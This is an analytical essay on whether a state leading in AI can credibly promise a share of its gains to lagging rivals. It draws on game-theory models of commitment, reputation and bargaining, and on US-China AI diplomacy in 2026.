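# How a leader in AI could guarantee a share of the gains to those who fall behind

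## The promise and why it is hard to believe

Advanced artificial intelligence could bring its developers great wealth, new medicines and military power. Several states and companies are competing to develop it first, and some researchers have proposed that the front-runner share its gains with the others, partly for fairness and partly because a rival that expects a share has less reason to race, neglect safety or attack. This strategic benefit depends on rivals believing they will receive a share. A front-runner gives up almost nothing by promising one today, and its rivals know that it will later be able to keep everything if its lead grows large enough.

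Suppose one state is a year ahead of another in AI (the numbers in this example are invented). The state that is ahead, the leader, offers to pay the other, the lagging party, a fifth of everything its AI earns, every year from now on, if the lagging party stops training its most advanced models. The lagging party stops at once, and its engineers find other work and its chips go out of date, but the leader's payments are spread over decades. Ten years later, the leader's economy may be a hundred times larger, and the lagging party may have nothing left that the leader needs. It is still owed a payment every year by a state that it cannot sue, outproduce or threaten.

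### Why a share could be enough

The deal is worth attempting because both sides could gain so much. Eric Drexler made this argument in terms of resources in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and returned to it in a 2024 essay of the same title. The name comes from "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

Drexler starts from a fixed stock of resources, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Ordinary growth changes this only a little. If the total rises by half and one side takes 90 percent of the new total, the other side ends up poorer than it began. But if AI multiplies the total by a thousand, as Drexler then supposes, even a side left with a tenth is far richer than before. He also assumes, as economists often do, that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth as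 much as the one before. Nearly all of the benefit then comes from growth, and the division matters much less.

Trying to take nearly everything is also risky, because it provokes resistance, and the side that tries may lose what a fair division would have given it. Suppose each side starts with one unit. A side that tries to seize 90 percent either succeeds or ends up with the one unit it started with.

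| | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Total to divide | 3 | 2,000 |
| Even split | 1.5 each | 1,000 each |
| One side takes 90 percent | 2.7 against 0.3 | 1,800 against 200 |
| Chance of success needed before seizing 90 percent beats an even split | 41 percent | 92 percent |

The last row follows from the logarithm. With thousandfold growth, a state should prefer the split to seizing unless its chance of success times log 1,800 exceeds log 1,000, which requires a chance above about 0.92. If failure meant a ruinous war rather than a return to the starting point, the required chance would be higher.

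### Where the argument stops

Drexler shows that a secure share is worth more than a fight over the whole, but not how to make the share secure. In the essay, he asserts that stable defense is possible between parties with very unequal resources and leaves most questions of security for further work.

The table shows why this omission matters. The risk of failing deters a leader from taking the gains instead of sharing them, but that risk is small for a leader that is far enough ahead. Once its chance of success passes 92 percent, the calculation favors taking over sharing.

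A second difficulty is the timing of the leader's choice. In a footnote, Drexler concedes that a strict logarithmic scale treats a move from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as equal to a move from $100 million to $200 million, although most people would care far more about the first. He replies that the difference between two enormous fortunes looks small from today's poverty. He adds that his argument requires the parties to face, in effect, a single decision that covers the whole expansion. But a leader that signs now and pays later faces at least two decisions. It makes the promise while it is still comparatively poor, and it decides whether to pay once it is rich, when the growth has already happened and only the division of the gains is left to decide.

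Drexler could fairly reply that if sharing reduces the leader's satisfaction so little, the leader would also gain little by breaking its promise. In the illustration, a leader that could hold all 2,000 units and gives away a tenth loses about 0.15 of a doubling, out of nearly eleven doublings gained. Modest goodwill or a modest penalty for default would be enough to outweigh that loss. This is a reason for hope, and it explains why an imperfect guarantee can still be useful. But the argument applies only to goods that people consume. Drexler says that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic," and a state may care about its rival's share chiefly because the rival could spend it on weapons. The lagging party also has to judge the goodwill of whoever will govern the leader in twenty years.

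### The terms of the problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides want a deal, but it fails because both know that one side will later gain by breaking it. Better communication does not solve this. Even if the leader is sincere when it signs and the lagging party believes this, the lagging party may still refuse.

The lagging party needs a credible promise, one that it has reason to expect the leader to keep when the time comes. Game theorists use a stricter test, under which keeping the promise must be the leader's best choice at that later moment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that real governments may believe a promise that fails the stricter test. A guarantee, then, is a promise of future shares plus the arrangements meant to make the leader keep it. The less likely the lagging party thinks it is to receive its share, the more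 the leader must offer to make stopping worthwhile, and below some level of trust no offer is large enough.

The problem is worst when the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that its holder can get its way against all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest, who write about the United States, identify two ways the prospect of such an advantage weakens promises. Penalties that look heavy today may be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions may also change, because new people take office and because those already there may want different things once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest discuss a promise that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations, which is narrower than a promise to share the gains. But any promise of a share must include the narrower one, because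 a state that has lost its independence has no way to collect its share.

Nobody knows whether AI can produce a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that it can, partly because the leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept, and experts dispute whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence in this way. But the fear of such an advantage is enough to make a guarantee relevant, because a government that thinks its rival has a one-in-five chance of gaining one has to plan for it. Its options include a reckless race to catch up and, at the extreme, a preventive war. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

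Uncertainty also helps the leader reassure a lagging state. Patell and Guest list three things that such a state may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to destroy its adversaries. Each doubt reduces the reassurance the lagging state needs. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise needs to hold only until the balance shifts again. Patell and Guest therefore find credible restraint difficult in the extreme case, where American dominance is certain, and more feasible under realistic doubt. The same probably holds for promises to pay, though the leader would have to keep delivering a share year after year, rather than only refrain from doing something.

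### Firms and states as promisers

A firm can make a binding promise in a way that a great power cannot. If one AI company contracts to pay another a tenth of its profits and doesn't, the second company can sue, and a court can order payment and seize assets if the first still doesn't pay. The first company has to pay even if it regrets the contract, because the state that runs the courts is stronger than the company.

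No comparable body can compel a great power. The International Court of Justice can rule against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, but it has no police and depends on the UN Security Council, where five states hold vetoes, to enforce its rulings. In June 1986 the court found that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for acts that included mining its harbors. The United States rejected the judgment and that October vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. It did so without anything close to a decisive strategic advantage.

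Contracts offer less assurance as the stakes rise. A contract with a leading AI company depends on the company's home government to enforce it, and that government could change the law, take over the company or forbid payments abroad. A foreign lagging party would therefore have to trust the government as well as the company, and it may not see the two as separate. Patell and Guest note that the US government awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military AI contracts worth up to $200 million. They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. A company with a decisive advantage might also be beyond the reach of its home courts. A good contract solves much of the problem between two companies of ordinary strength in the same country, but very little of it between Washington and Beijing.

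### How things stood at the end of 2026

The United States was ahead in AI in 2026. In late September, Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests of AI models into a single index, gave the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58. By Xiaomi's own account, which SiliconANGLE reported that month, the best Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, was its MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, about 12 points lower. It is hard to convert that gap into months, because the top American score had risen by five points in three weeks, and Chinese companies may have stronger models that they have not released. President Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but that is a politician's estimate. Neither lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

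At home, the American government relied on a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding." The commitments cover the companies' own conduct and give no rival a claim on their gains.

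The American and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both sides announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Both official texts, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give the purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits." The word "benefits" leaves room for discussing how to share the gains, but the American account of the November agenda dealt with risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of incident warnings, methods of testing models before release and keeping human judgment in command, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI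 Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

The most definite result came from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained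 how anyone would monitor compliance. An unwritten understanding with no inspection is weak evidence that the two could manage a promise worth trillions of dollars.

In the public record up to early December, neither government had offered the other a share of its gains from AI. Trump came closest to discussing the idea in September, when he rejected it, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins," as quoted in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). That same week the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries' data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi has spoken more warmly of sharing. His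 July address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), called for AI to drive "shared prosperity" and offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, regional cooperation centers and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but nothing in the package would compensate a rival for giving up the race.

The United States came closest to reassuring China on December 1, days before a fourth meeting between the two presidents. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation of China" or regime change there, though it did insist on a favorable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Chinese officials may well believe that he meant it, but the statement was easy to make and does not bind his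 successor.

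## Testing whether the promise would be kept

Governments and companies keep many promises that nobody could force them to keep, because they want others to go on dealing with them. A state that defaults on its debts, for example, usually pays more to borrow afterwards. This pressure needs no court or treaty body, so anyone judging a guarantee should first ask whether concern for reputation alone would be enough to make the leader keep it.

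Whether the leader would keep its promise depends on three quantities: the value to the leader of a year's cooperation from its partners (b), its gain from breaking the promise (G), and the weight it puts on next year compared with this year (d). A leader with a d of 0.9 values next year's income at nine tenths of this year's. If the leader breaks its promise, it collects G at once and loses b in every later year. In today's terms, those losses are db, d²b, d³b and so on, which add up to d/(1 − d) × b. The leader keeps its promise as long as this sum is at least as large as G.

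Suppose d is 0.9, which makes the multiplier 9, and G is 50 (all the numbers in this chapter's illustrations are invented). If cooperation is worth 10 a year, the leader would lose 90 by breaking its promise, so it keeps its promise. If cooperation is worth only 5 a year, an equally honest and patient leader would lose 45, so it would break it.

Only cooperation that partners would withdraw if the leader broke its promise counts toward b. Some partners may not notice a missed payment, and others may not care about a broken promise to a country they dislike. If half of the cooperation would continue anyway, a leader that gains 10 a year from cooperation risks losing only 5, and the promise fails even though the technology hasn't changed.

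### When the leader stops needing partners

Partners are useful to a leader for the work their people do, the goods they sell and the protection they provide. AI could make cooperation less valuable by replacing much of this. Systems that do most office and research work would reduce the need for foreign engineers, automated factories could produce at home what the leader now imports, and autonomous weapons could replace allied troops. Meanwhile G would grow, because breaking the promise would let the leader keep a share of a far larger economy and keep its rivals weak. If G doubled to 100 in the illustration, cooperation would have to be worth more than 11 a year for the leader to keep its promise.

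The Folk Theorem, a result in game theory, explains why repeated dealings can support cooperation. Parties that care enough about the future can cooperate indefinitely, provided they do not know which round will be the last. Each can threaten, for instance, to stop cooperating forever after a single betrayal. If the parties know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it. The threat to stop cooperating then has no force in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation fails from the start.

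In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American research organization RAND model AI development as a repeated game in which two countries choose each round between a cautious and an accelerated pace. Artificial general intelligence, which could substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game. The researchers find that cooperation can last if arrival in any given round is unlikely and if, until then, the countries do better when both are cautious than when both rush. As arrival becomes more likely, the threat of future punishment matters less and the prize for coming first matters more.

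The formula can also account for a similar risk, the chance each year of a breakthrough after which the leader no longer needs anyone. If b is 10, G is 50 and the leader can take the gain only now, the promise fails once that chance passes about 7 percent a year. If the leader could take the gain at any time, it might do better to keep its partners' cooperation until the breakthrough and break its word afterwards, when it would lose nothing by doing so. Several years of punctual payment before the breakthrough would therefore be poor evidence that the leader would keep paying after it.

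In the extreme case, the betrayed party cannot retaliate at all. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Fearon explains that repetition does not help them, however much they value the future, because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead before the next round. A leader that could end its rival's independence would be in a similar position.

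This collapse depends on AI development having something like a finishing line, which it may not have. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, call the case for a definite endpoint speculative and suggest that companies may instead face a perpetual race to stay ahead. A leader in such a race could still need customers, suppliers and allies, and its reputation would keep its value. But the paper also cites research which found that perpetual races tend to leave one firm entrenched in the lead. Assessing a guarantee therefore involves estimating whether the leader will need what its partners supply for as long as the payments are due to run.

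### Why a growing lead limits what the leader can promise

Fearon addresses the broader puzzle of why states fight at all. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is nearly always a division that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may still fight is that one of them is growing stronger and cannot commit to forgoing the better terms its strength will bring. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict, and that what matters is a large, rapid shift in power.

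In a numerical example of his model, two states divide one unit of wealth a year. Each values next year's wealth at 0.9 of this year's, so the stream is worth 10 today. Either state can start a war, which destroys a fifth of the wealth and gives the rest to the winner for good. At present each has an even chance of winning, so each could expect 4 from fighting, and both would prefer a peaceful even split, which gives each 5.

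Now suppose that the leader's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent next year. From then on it could expect the equivalent of 0.72 a year from a war (0.9 × 0.8), and it will accept no less in peace. The most it can credibly promise the lagging party is therefore 0.28 a year, which is worth 2.52 today. Even if the leader also gives up all of this year's unit, the lagging party gets only 3.52, so it does better by fighting now for an expected 4. Both would still do better with the even split than with a war, but the lagging party has no reason to expect the split to last.

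Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount the leader could secure by force grows by more than peace would save. Here that amount rises from 4 today to 7.2 next year, or 6.48 at today's value, an increase of 2.48. Peace would save only 2, because the two sides could expect a total of 8 from war instead of the full 10, so bargaining breaks down. If the leader's chance of winning rose only to 75 percent, the leader could credibly offer the lagging party a total of 4.6, and the peace would hold.

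A decisive strategic advantage is the limiting case, in which the leader is certain to win with little loss to itself. Such a leader could not credibly promise anything for the years after the shift, so the lagging party could count only on what it received this year, one unit out of ten.

Fearon stresses that the distrust in this model arises because one party will later have both the power and the incentive to ask for more, not because either side misreads the other. He gives the example of Russia before 1914, whose growing army alarmed Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise moderation in the Balkans, but Fearon considers such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to give way, and Russia would have pressed its advantage whatever its original intentions. Fearon claims only that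 this problem may have made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

The problem is worse when the concession shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have considered vital to the defense of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A lagging party that stops training advanced models makes a similar concession, because stopping reduces its ability to insist on payment later.

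These results apply to AI with two reservations. First, both models assume that a state takes whatever its bargaining power allows, so they show that the leader's incentives would not make it keep its promise, but not that the leader would break it. Second, the lagging party's alternative to a deal may be to keep racing instead of going to war. The same reasoning applies, because the lagging party still has an option today that it will lose if it waits. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

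### What penalties can do and gestures cannot

If incentives are the problem, the leader can try to change them or to prove that it is not the kind of state that would take advantage. Patell and Guest examine both approaches in a model with one leader and one rival. The leader is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing from dominating the rival, or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a costly signal of restraint. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides. If there is no war, the leader gets a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

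A leader might accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise, which political scientists call tying its hands. The penalty works only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 60, an aggressive leader will make the promise, wait, break it and finish 40 ahead. If the penalty is 100 or more, it gains nothing by breaking the promise. Restrained and aggressive leaders will then make the same promise and keep it, so the rival can't tell which kind it is dealing with but doesn't need to.

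The leader might instead make a sacrifice that does not depend on its later conduct, such as destroying some of its weapons or giving money away. Such sacrifices can be informative in other settings, because a state that is bluffing will not give up as much as one that is serious. Here, however, an aggressive leader would give up more than a restrained one. Being believed benefits a restrained leader only by averting a war in which it would lose 10, so it will give up no more than 10. An aggressive leader averts the same war and then gets to dominate, so it will give up as much as 110. Any sacrifice large enough to deter an aggressive leader would therefore also deter a restrained one. Spreading the sacrifice over later years makes no difference as long as the leader owes it however it behaves.

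Much of what a leader might offer to show good faith could also come from an aggressive leader. A leader that gives its rivals free computing time this year shows that it has computing time to spare, and perhaps that it wants to avoid a confrontation, but both are equally true of an aggressive leader. The gift can still be worth having, because the rival keeps what it has received and, if the gift makes it stronger, will be harder to cheat later. But a lagging party should not treat the gift as evidence that the leader will keep its promise.

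Patell and Guest do find one way a conditional penalty could separate the two kinds of leader. An aggressive leader might fear that its rival would catch up and become dangerous unless the leader used its advantage. If it feared this more than a war today, and the penalty exceeded 110, it would refuse to make the promise, and the refusal would reveal that it was aggressive. This depends on an aggressive leader preferring an early war to an advantage it could not use, and a negotiator cannot create that preference.

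It is hard to find a large enough penalty for breaking the promise. The leader's own voters may not punish it for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefit, and other states may no longer be able to punish it. Collateral, such as assets that the leader forfeits if it breaks the promise, does not depend on anyone's disapproval, but it must also be large enough. A promise to pay would need a smaller penalty than a promise not to dominate a rival, because the leader gains less from stopping the payments than from dominating, provided that it could not use its military power to escape the penalty.

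### How much trust the lagging party needs

A lagging party needs the promise to be a better bet than its alternative, not a certainty. The size of the gains affects the value of both the promise and the alternative. Comparing the two allows a numerical test of the argument from abundance, which holds that enormous gains should make sharing easy.

Suppose that the winner of a race gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, and that the lagging party has a 0.3 chance of winning. The leader promises it 3,000 units if it drops out. If the promise fails, the lagging party gets 1, the same as if it had raced and lost. As in Drexler's argument, the value of wealth is its logarithm, here to base 10, so each tenfold increase adds one point. The winner's 10,000 units are then worth 4 points, the promised 3,000 about 3.48, and a single unit 0.

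Racing is worth 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 points. Accepting the promise is worth q × 3.48, where q is the lagging party's estimate of the chance that the leader will keep it. The lagging party should accept only if q exceeds 1.2/3.48, or about 0.35.

If the pie were a hundred times larger and the loser still got 1 unit, winning would be worth 6 points and the promised share, now 300,000 units, about 5.48. The threshold would be 1.8/5.48, or about 0.33, so the trust required would fall by less than two percentage points. The drop is small because growth raises the appeal of winning the race at nearly the same rate as the appeal of a kept promise. However large the pie becomes, the threshold never falls below 0.3, the lagging party's chance of winning. If the loser also got a hundred times more, the threshold would stay at 0.35, because multiplying every outcome by the same number adds the same number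 of points to each.

The size of the share and the lagging party's prospects matter much more. The table gives the lowest q at which that party should accept, for the original pie of 10,000.

| Share promised | 10 percent chance of winning the race | 30 percent chance | 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 percent | 60 percent | 100 percent |
| 1,000 | 13 percent | 40 percent | 67 percent |
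| 3,000 | 12 percent | 35 percent | 58 percent |
| 5,000 | 11 percent | 32 percent | 54 percent |

Raising the offer from 1 percent of the gains to 10 percent makes a lagging party much more willing to stop competing, but raising it from 30 percent to 50 percent adds very little. If the party thinks it is more likely to win than the leader is to keep its promise, it will refuse even an offer of all the gains. A party that is far behind needs little trust in the leader, because it gives up little by stopping.

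Improving what the lagging party would have after a betrayal lowers the trust required far more than growth does. If that party were sure of keeping 10 units, a thousandth of the original pie, whatever the leader did, the trust required would fall from 35 percent to about 8 percent. The logarithm exaggerates this somewhat, since it treats going from 1 unit to 10 as equal to going from 1,000 to 10,000. The direction of the effect is still right, and it suggests that a negotiator should focus less on enlarging the promised share and more on securing a modest amount that the leader cannot take back.

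### Shared disaster

The calculation leaves out several things. The loser of a race might copy the winner's technology and do well, in which case racing is safer than it looks and the lagging party needs more trust before it will stop. The lagging party might also value independence in ways that no quantity of goods can represent. Most importantly, racing could end in disaster for everyone, for example through a war or an AI system that nobody controls.

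Suppose that a race carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves each side with a hundredth of a unit, worth minus 2 points, and that the deal removes this risk. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.56 points, and the threshold for q falls from 35 percent to 16 percent. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore lower the threshold, which abundance cannot do.

Abraham and colleagues generalize this idea in a one-round model. Coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and both countries lose c to a disaster if either races. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that stays cautious while the other races still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Racing is the best choice, whatever the other country does, when (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. When c is greater, mutual caution becomes stable, because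 neither country gains by abandoning it alone.

A promise to share changes the other side of this inequality by narrowing the gap between first and second place. With the values from the earlier example, 4 points for the winner and 0 for the loser, and x at 0.3, the loss from a disaster must exceed 0.8 points for mutual caution to be stable without sharing. If each country promised the other 3,000 units and both were certain to deliver, that threshold would fall to about 0.07. If each thought the other's promise had a 50 percent chance of being kept, it would be about 0.44. So a promise that the two sides only half believe can still be worth making if both also fear what a race might cause.

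Fear can only partly substitute for trust. Even when c is large, mutual racing is also stable in the model, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that each side needs a way to verify the other's restraint. They also assume that both sides agree about the danger. But a leader confident in its own safety work may see little risk in continuing, while the lagging party, which has to rely on that work without being able to inspect it, may see a great deal.

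### How far the replies go

One reply, which follows from Drexler's argument, is that a very rich leader loses little by being generous. Whether this is true depends on what the leader has promised. If it promised a fixed percentage, its loss on the logarithmic scale stays the same however large the total becomes. Handing over 3,000 units out of 10,000 lowers the leader's score by 0.15 points, and so does handing over 300,000 out of a million. To keep its word in either case, the leader has to care about doing so as much as it would care about being 43 percent richer.

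A fixed sum takes a smaller share of the leader's wealth as that wealth grows. Paying 3,000 out of a million takes only 0.3 percent, and a leader with even a slight regard for its word might do it. But a fixed sum is a worse offer to a rival that could win the whole million. In the illustration, the lagging party would have to put q above 52 percent to accept it, compared with 33 percent for a promise of 30 percent. Whoever drafts a guarantee therefore has to choose between a percentage, which gives the leader more reason to break its promise, and a fixed sum, which attracts the lagging party less. A fixed sum also poses a problem for the guarantor, because a leader with a million units that would hardly miss 3,000 would hardly mind a fine of 3,000 either.

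A second reply is that a leader with a decisive advantage would still care somewhat about its reputation. Patell and Guest accept this. They suggest that the United States might prefer to prosper as an admired country than to rule as a tyrannical one, and they cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that a state's assurances can be more believable when breaking them would damage its reputation. But they expect this concern to be too weak to sustain a promise on its own. That seems right for a promise the leader has strong reasons to break, but concern for its reputation might be enough for a promise that is easy to keep, such as sharing a vaccine it has already developed.

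The leader may also have moral reasons to pay. None of the models above rules this out, and Patell and Guest include a leader that does not want to dominate. Askell and colleagues, who treat AI companies as purely profit-seeking only to study a bad case, point out that the companies' owners and employees care about the effects of their work. They warn that assuming otherwise can help bring the bad case about. The same could happen between states if a lagging party treats betrayal as inevitable and so gives the leader less reason to be loyal. Moral reasons are a weak guarantee because outsiders can't inspect them, an aggressive leader can imitate them, and the government that has them may lose office. They justify raising q somewhat, but the penalties are still needed.

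The strongest reply is that rivals are uncertain, so partial reassurance may be enough. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from preventive war as long as the chance that the leader will exploit its advantage is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. They derive this threshold for a restrained leader that may later turn aggressive, but the calculation is the same whatever the source of the doubt. If war would do the rival 10 units of harm and domination 50, it can tolerate a 20 percent chance. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 percent chance that the leader will obtain one. Before any reassurance, if it assumes the leader would certainly exploit that advantage, the danger is 25 percent. Measures that persuaded it there was a 40 percent chance of restraint would lower the danger to 15 percent,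 and it would have no reason to attack.

The same method helps with a promise to pay. Suppose the lagging party thinks the leader would pay with 70 percent probability if it still needed its partners, and with 10 percent probability if it had gained a decisive advantage. If the lagging party puts the chance of such an advantage at 20 percent, q is 58 percent, well above the 35 percent required in the earlier example. If it puts the chance at 80 percent, q is 22 percent and it should refuse. The switch from accepting to refusing comes at about 59 percent. Two advisers who agree about the leader's character could therefore give their government opposite advice about the same guarantee, because they disagree about how likely AI is to give the leader a decisive advantage.

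## Choosing when to make the deal

The terms a lagging party can get depend on its chance of winning the race when it signs, and that chance changes over time. Two shipowners who each fear losing a vessel can agree to share any loss, but once one ship has sunk, the owner of the other has no reason to sign. Similarly, states can agree to share the gains from AI while they do not yet know which of them will win the race.

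### What uncertainty is worth

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a numerical example of this idea in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In the example, the United States and China are in a race that one of them will win outright unless they make a deal. As in the previous chapter, the winner gets 10,000 units (4 points) and the loser gets 1 unit (0 points).

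A state with an even chance of winning can expect 2 points from the race. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2 points, so that is the least the state should accept instead of racing. Its rival has the same minimum. A deal therefore needs only 200 units to satisfy both, leaving 9,800 for them to divide as they like. As the odds become more uneven, the leader's minimum rises much faster than the lagging party's minimum falls.

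| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader should accept | Least the lagging party should accept | Surplus as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 | 100 | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60 percent |
| 95 percent | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37 percent |
| 99 percent | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9 percent |

Some deal is possible unless one side is certain to win. But both sides prefer an even split to racing only while each has between roughly an 8 and 92 percent chance of winning, because a leader with better odds would rather race.

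The figures in the lagging party's column depend heavily on the assumptions. Forethought supposes that each state has 10 units today, so the column implies that a state with a one-in-ten chance of winning would settle for a quarter of what it already has, which few governments would accept. If the loser of the race could expect to keep its 10 units, the lagging party would require about 20 units instead of 2.5. The change matters less at even odds, where each side would require 316 units and the surplus would still be about 94 percent.

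### The cost of waiting

In Forethought's model, waiting to learn more before making the deal reduces the expected surplus, whatever the present odds. Each side's estimate of its odds will on average be the same next year as it is today, because a side that expected good news would already have raised its estimate. But the surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance toward even.

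Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning the race, and next year's news will either lower this to 70 percent or raise it to 90 percent, with equal probability (these odds are invented). The surplus today is 8,409 units. It would rise by 944 if the race became closer and fall by 2,392 if the leader pulled away. On average, it would fall by 724.

The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always divided the surplus equally, the leader would get 5,789 units by signing now and an average of 6,148 by signing next year, while the lagging party would get less by waiting. Forethought replies that the lagging party can offer the leader a larger share to sign now. That works in this example, but the range of terms that both sides would accept is narrower than the fall in the surplus suggests. A late deal would still divide all 10,000 units, so signing now only avoids a gamble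 over the terms. The leader should accept anything above 6,091 units, and the lagging party should be willing to offer up to 6,241. Delay does more harm if one side has won by then, or is sure that it will, because the two sides would then never make a deal.

### How large the gap can be

Forethought's calculation assumes that both sides keep their agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines which deals two rival states would keep honoring if nobody enforced them.

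In each round of the model, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, which brings in income and has some chance of being the transformative breakthrough that ends the race. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Under the pact, the lagging state does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so it stays the same number of discoveries ahead. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If either state cheats, both permanently return to their ordinary racing strategies.

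The pact assures the leader of coming first and gives the lagging party a growing stock of free technology. Whether both will keep the pact depends on the gap between them and on the value of an ordinary discovery. If that value is below a certain threshold, a wide enough gap always prevents a race, because either the lagging party gives up without being offered technology or the leader shares its technology to avoid the accidents that its rival's research would cause.

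Above that value, a lagging party without a deal will do research however far behind it is, and a wide enough gap always leads to a race. The pact may then hold only if the initial gap lies between a lower and an upper limit. A lagging party that is too close would rather try to win, and a leader that is too far ahead doesn't fear a race enough to keep sharing. In one numerical example, the pact holds only if the gap is two discoveries. The lagging party would break it at a gap of one, and the leader would break it at three or more.

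Stafford and Trager find this middle range when discoveries come quickly, each is unlikely to be the breakthrough, ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, and the stakes of coming first are high. High stakes help because they give the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the penalty for losing in the example falls from 4 a round to 1, the lagging party would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would break it at any gap. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap works.

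This seems to contradict Forethought's advice to sign as early as possible, since two nearly equal rivals may be too close for the pact to work. The conflict arises partly because the two deals offer different things. Stafford and Trager's pact leaves the breakthrough entirely to the leader, which is a poor offer to a state with nearly an even chance of making it, while Forethought's deal splits the main prize evenly. Close rivals would probably have to bargain over that prize, but a state some way behind might settle for a steady supply of technology.

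The pact also depends on the gap between the two sides staying the same. If the leader pays cash instead of sharing technology, it keeps advancing while the lagging party stands still, so it has less and less to gain from paying. In some versions of the model, both sides can foresee when payments will stop, so the deal collapses from the last payment backward, as in a repeated game with a known last round. In other versions, a cash deal holds but a technology deal does not.

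Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. States without the bomb objected to being permanently divided from those that had it, and the superpowers added promises of civilian nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. In Stafford and Trager's reading, several states were close enough to a bomb to make the offer worthwhile, and most were far enough away to accept it. This reading is disputed. Dane Swango (2014) argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping the states that renounced the bomb.

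Stafford and Trager do not say how to measure such a gap in practice. A negotiator cannot use their result to judge whether the 12-point gap between American and Chinese models in September 2026 was too wide, too narrow or about right.

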